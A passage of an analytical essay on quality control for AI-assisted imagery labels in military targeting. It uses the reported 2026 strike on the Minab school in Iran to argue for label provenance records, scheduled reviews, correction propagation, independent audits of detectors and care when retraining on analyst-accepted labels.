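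Hughes and colleagues propose that British analysts receive technical measures, such as precision and recall at different thresholds, and reduce them to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its consistency over time. Analysts would then combine these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose the likelihood term and the confidence statement. This is simple enough to use, but a single rating can hide a difference in how well the model performs on concrete and on snow. Hughes and colleagues also call for official British guidance on AI and uncertainty. The UK Government's 2025 explanation of its likelihood and confidence scales does not mention AI.

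According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp said in May that NGA was finalising a framework for its use of AI, including governance. That description is too general to show whether the framework will cover scores. In the meantime, a unit can require analysts to record how they chose a likelihood term from the software's test results.

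## Correcting labels after they are filed

An Il-76 may leave the airfield within a day, but its label can stay in a database for years. Other units copy the label onto maps and into summaries, often without the date or the analyst's name. Outdated labels are harder to notice on buildings than on aircraft, because an analyst can see at once that a parking space is empty, but a barracks that has become a clinic may look almost the same from above. The barracks label was correct when the analyst made it, and nothing in the entry shows that the building's use has since changed.

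### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), satellite images and maps place the school in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building once belonged to the base, but its owners fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. Newser reports that satellite images also showed a separate entrance and, from as early as 2017, playground markings. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media give a higher toll.

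The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the bombing, though the press treats the question as more settled. A Reuters analysis in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found signs that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the group of buildings. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, an account of Bloomberg's September reporting. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but in July he said that old intelligence or a mistake was possible.

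The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays an account, published by Bloomberg in June, of how the school became a target. The account comes from unnamed officials and other people familiar with the inquiry. They said an analyst noticed in 2019 that a site listed as a naval facility in the official target database had become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the site several times in later years and left the entry unchanged.

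A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years ago, but that too few of the staffs and agencies involved found out. The official and Bloomberg's sources may not be independent of each other. Much of the other coverage retells Bloomberg's reports, so counting articles would exaggerate the evidence for the 2019 note.

Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, describes a second failure. Its sources say senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

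An Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted the findings of the official investigation in April. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Until they are published, outsiders cannot say how much each failure contributed.

### Whether AI played a part

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, which is built into the platform, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither statement establishes that software suggested the school as a target.

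Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that humans were at fault for the strike on a school in Iran. According to Newser's summary of that report, the military treated the school as a fixed military site, a kind of target for which it uses AI less.

Bloomberg reported that the school was already mislabeled as a naval facility in 2019, in a database from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. The label was probably correct when the building belonged to the base. No public evidence shows that image recognition software classified the school as a naval facility.

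Software may have contributed in another way. According to *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's September report, some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the entry was sound. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

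The claims that staff waited for an alert and that commanders bypassed warnings can both be true. A warning that an entry is old would apply to many targets and would not single out the school. The staff in Bloomberg's account apparently expected something more specific, such as an alert that other sources contradicted the entry.

### What to record with each label

A later user can judge a label only if the entry shows where it came from. Here is an invented record for a building at the northern airfield:

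| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Barracks |
| Made by | Analyst 14, after seeing the software's label |
| Software | Version 3.2, score 0.81 |
| Image | Satellite, 12 January 2026, 30-centimetre pixels |
| Reason | Inside the base fence; military trucks at the door |
| Last fresh look | 12 January 2026 |
| Review by | 12 July 2026 |
| Copies sent to | Regional map, target database, training set |
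| Status | Current |

The reason recorded for a label helps a later analyst see what would overturn it. If the reason is "inside the base fence" and a new wall now separates the building from the base, the reason is no longer true and the label should be checked again, even if the roof hasn't changed.

A label's record must keep the date of the image separate from the date of the last edit. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in 2026 may give a 2019 judgment a 2026 date, and a reader could think the judgment is recent. The same can happen when a reviewer approves an entry without opening a new image. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised concerns. The public accounts do not show what those reviewers looked at. A reviewer who starts from the words "naval facility"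 may well anchor on them, so a review should begin with a recent image and the old label hidden.

### Setting review dates

How often to review a label depends on how quickly sites of that kind change. If a share $h$ of them changes use each year, the share of labels that are out of date after $t$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^t$$

If 2% of sites change each year, an invented rate, 13% of labels are out of date after seven years. An agency that wants to keep that share to 5% or less has to review each label about every two and a half years. If 10% of sites change each year, it has to review them about every six months.

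The agency can estimate $h$ from its own reviews by counting how many sites had changed since the last look. It should count sites near cities separately from remote ones, because an interval based on the average would be too long for the group that changes faster.

Reviews take a lot of work. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of Bloomberg's June report, describes an American effort that began in 2017 to refresh several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. Updating the most important information took more than a year. Some target data for low-priority areas such as Syria was 10 to 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

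If an agency can't keep up with reviews, a label should automatically change to "expired" on its review date. Analysts could still use expired labels to guide a search, but the system should block anyone from adding one to a strike list without a new check. A named officer should have to give a written reason to override the block, so that commanders can't dismiss it as easily as a warning.

Software can help choose which labels to review first. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want labels compared automatically with public services such as Google Maps, with a person checking any conflict. The Minab school had a website and appeared in business listings, so such a comparison might have flagged it.

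Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian, and the comparison flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. An analyst then has 65 sites to check, 16 of which have changed. Checking them is well worth a few days. But four of the 935 unflagged sites have also changed, so an analyst can't rely on the absence of a flag instead of looking at the site.

### Sending corrections to every copy

According to Bloomberg, the correction was stored for almost seven years where the people choosing targets would not see it. At least two databases for notes on imagery have never been linked to the official target database. MARS, the more automated system intended to replace the target database, is years behind schedule.

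The simplest way to keep labels consistent is to store them only in a master record. A map can link to that record and fetch the current label whenever someone opens the map. Bloomberg quotes a Pentagon targeting document, revised in April 2026, that similarly directs the whole targeting system to exchange standardised intelligence and not to rely on local databases.

Some copies of a label are unavoidable, because ships lose their connections and allies run their own systems. Each copy must include the master record's identifier, and the master record must list everyone who has a copy. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of potential targets and assigns each one a "basic encyclopedia" reference. That reference could serve as the identifier. Recipients should also have to confirm that they have made the correction. If a label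 is in eight systems and each update has a 95% chance of getting through, the chance that all eight receive it is 66%.

The old label should stay in the record, marked as replaced. If someone deletes it, a routine import from an outdated copy can put it back, and the system will treat it as new information.

Other users should be able to see an analyst's doubt about a label before it is resolved. Any analyst who opens the record should be able to mark it "disputed", and that status should appear on every copy until a named reviewer resolves it. Users may miss a note kept in a separate tool. In his letter, Kaine asks whether formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards.

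Correcting a label may also mean updating a no-strike list, which the Pentagon keeps for schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A building that has become a school should be added to that list and removed from the target list. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that cuts to the office stopped its work on updating it.

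### A fresh look before anyone acts

A label can be wrong even before its review date, so someone who did not make it should check it before each consequential use. That person should answer "What is this building?" before seeing the database entry. The check needs a recent image and at least one source from outside the database.

American targeting procedure already includes checks that could catch a wrong label. Newser reports that if someone had flagged the site as a school, the military should have taken it off the target list and rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A separate, optional process called target vetting tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

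A basic check takes a modest amount of time for targets chosen well in advance. If an analyst spends 20 minutes per site looking at a recent image and searching public sources, checking 1,000 sites takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. This is far less than a full legal and intelligence review, but it may be enough to notice a playground. Targets that appear during the fighting leave less time for checks, which is a good reason to finish checking the planned ones early.

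The check also needs people whose job is to look for civilians. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on the team checked the Minab site before the strike.

### Watching the software after deployment

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards." Without such checks, Lewis argues, a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

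A detector's override rate, the share of its labels that analysts reject or change, is the signal that takes the least effort to collect, but it is easy to misread. The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 tiles and the careful analyst who rejects 15% of the real aircraft and 90% of the false alarms.

| Situation | Override rate | Audited precision | Audited recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and analyst as before | 67% | 31% | 90% |
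| Analyst accepts half the labels unseen | 33% | 31% | 90% |
| Detector raises half as many false alarms | 54% | 48% | 90% |
| Detector misses 33 aircraft instead of 10 | 71% | 25% | 67% |

The largest drop in the override rate comes from an analyst who has stopped checking, and a manager could easily report that drop as an improvement in the software. In the last row, the software misses more than three times as many aircraft as before, but the override rate hardly changes because analysts can't override a label the software never produced.

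The agency therefore also needs to audit the software's accuracy by having people label a sample of images without seeing its output. Suppose each month's sample contains 100 known aircraft, and the detector normally finds 90% of them (its recall). If the agency investigates whenever the detector finds 83 or fewer, chance variation will cause a needless investigation about once in four years. If recall drops to 80%, there is an 81% chance of an investigation in the first month. If it drops to 85%, the chance is only 33% in any one month and 70% over three months, so a smaller drop takes longer to detect.

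These odds hold only if the 100 aircraft come from many places and days. The agency should also plot the results separately for each region, sensor and type of ground.

Actual harm should be examined as closely as test results. The US military normally assesses strike damage in three stages, and in the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources say nobody had ordered that stage for the Minab strike by early July, and that Central Command restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. A US official disputed the criticism and told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Either way, people who were still choosing targets had to wait for lessons from the strike.

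### Testing every update

An update can improve a detector on average but make it worse where an agency needs it. In the earlier test, the detector found 450 of 500 aircraft, including 30 of the 50 on snow. Suppose a new version finds 460, including 25 that the old version missed, but misses 15 that the old version found. If 12 of those 15 and only two of the 25 are on snow, recall on snow falls from 60% to 40%, while overall recall rises from 90% to 92%.

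To see how a new version of the software changes the labels, the agency has to run the old and new versions on the same tiles and open the ones where the labels differ. It also has to repeat the calibration test and reset the threshold. For the first few weeks, it can run the old version in the background and send tiles with differing labels to an analyst. It also needs a way to go back to the old version quickly.

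If engineers discover that version 3.2 of the software confused tankers with transports, the agency can use the version number in each label's record to find every label that version influenced and send those for review. Without the version number, it would have to recheck every label filed while version 3.2 was in use or leave the errors in place.

Changes to the surrounding system need tests too. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike. It can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian, but it still can't correct the official database. The report gives no figure for how many outdated entries the new checks catch. Central Command could measure this by running the checks on old versions of entries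 that analysts have since corrected. Staff who already expected Maven to catch such errors may rely on it even more now, so they need to know the result.

### Retraining on labels that analysts accepted

NGA wants to turn analysts' records into training labels, but training rewards a network for matching its labels even when they are wrong. Suppose the software marks every long white roof of a certain kind as an aircraft, and analysts accept a share $q$ of those labels. If the network gives all such roofs the score $s$, its average loss is

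$$-q\ln s-(1-q)\ln(1-s)$$

This is lowest when $s=q$. In the second Israeli radar experiment, analysts accepted about 40% of the aid's false alarms. If the agency's analysts did the same, retraining would push the score for a white roof towards 0.40. If they accepted only 10%, the score would move towards 0.10, and a threshold of 0.20 would hide the roofs.

Misses can do more damage. Suppose the software marks 60% of aircraft on snow and analysts confirm 70% of those. Only 42% of the aircraft enter the training set as aircraft, and the other 58% enter as empty ground. If the network can't distinguish the two groups, its score for any aircraft on snow moves towards 0.42, and a threshold of 0.50 hides all of them. If it can, it learns to give the harder ones even lower scores. Real results would probably fall between these two cases.

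A test drawn from the same records would give the old software a recall of 100% on snow, because the records would contain only aircraft that the software had marked.

These figures are calculations, and the public accounts of Maven include no measurement of the effect. An agency can measure it by training two copies of the same detector on the same images, one using labels that analysts accepted and the other using labels from people who had not seen the software's answer. Testing both on a separate set of independently labelled tiles shows how much less accurate the detector is when trained on the accepted labels.

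The agency can still use accepted labels for training. The "made by" field in the record shows whether an analyst answered before or after seeing the software's label, and the agency can give more weight to labels from analysts who answered before. Tiles that nobody searched should enter the training set as "unknown" so that the training program does not treat them as empty. The independently labelled test tiles must stay out of training, however scarce images of aircraft on snow become.
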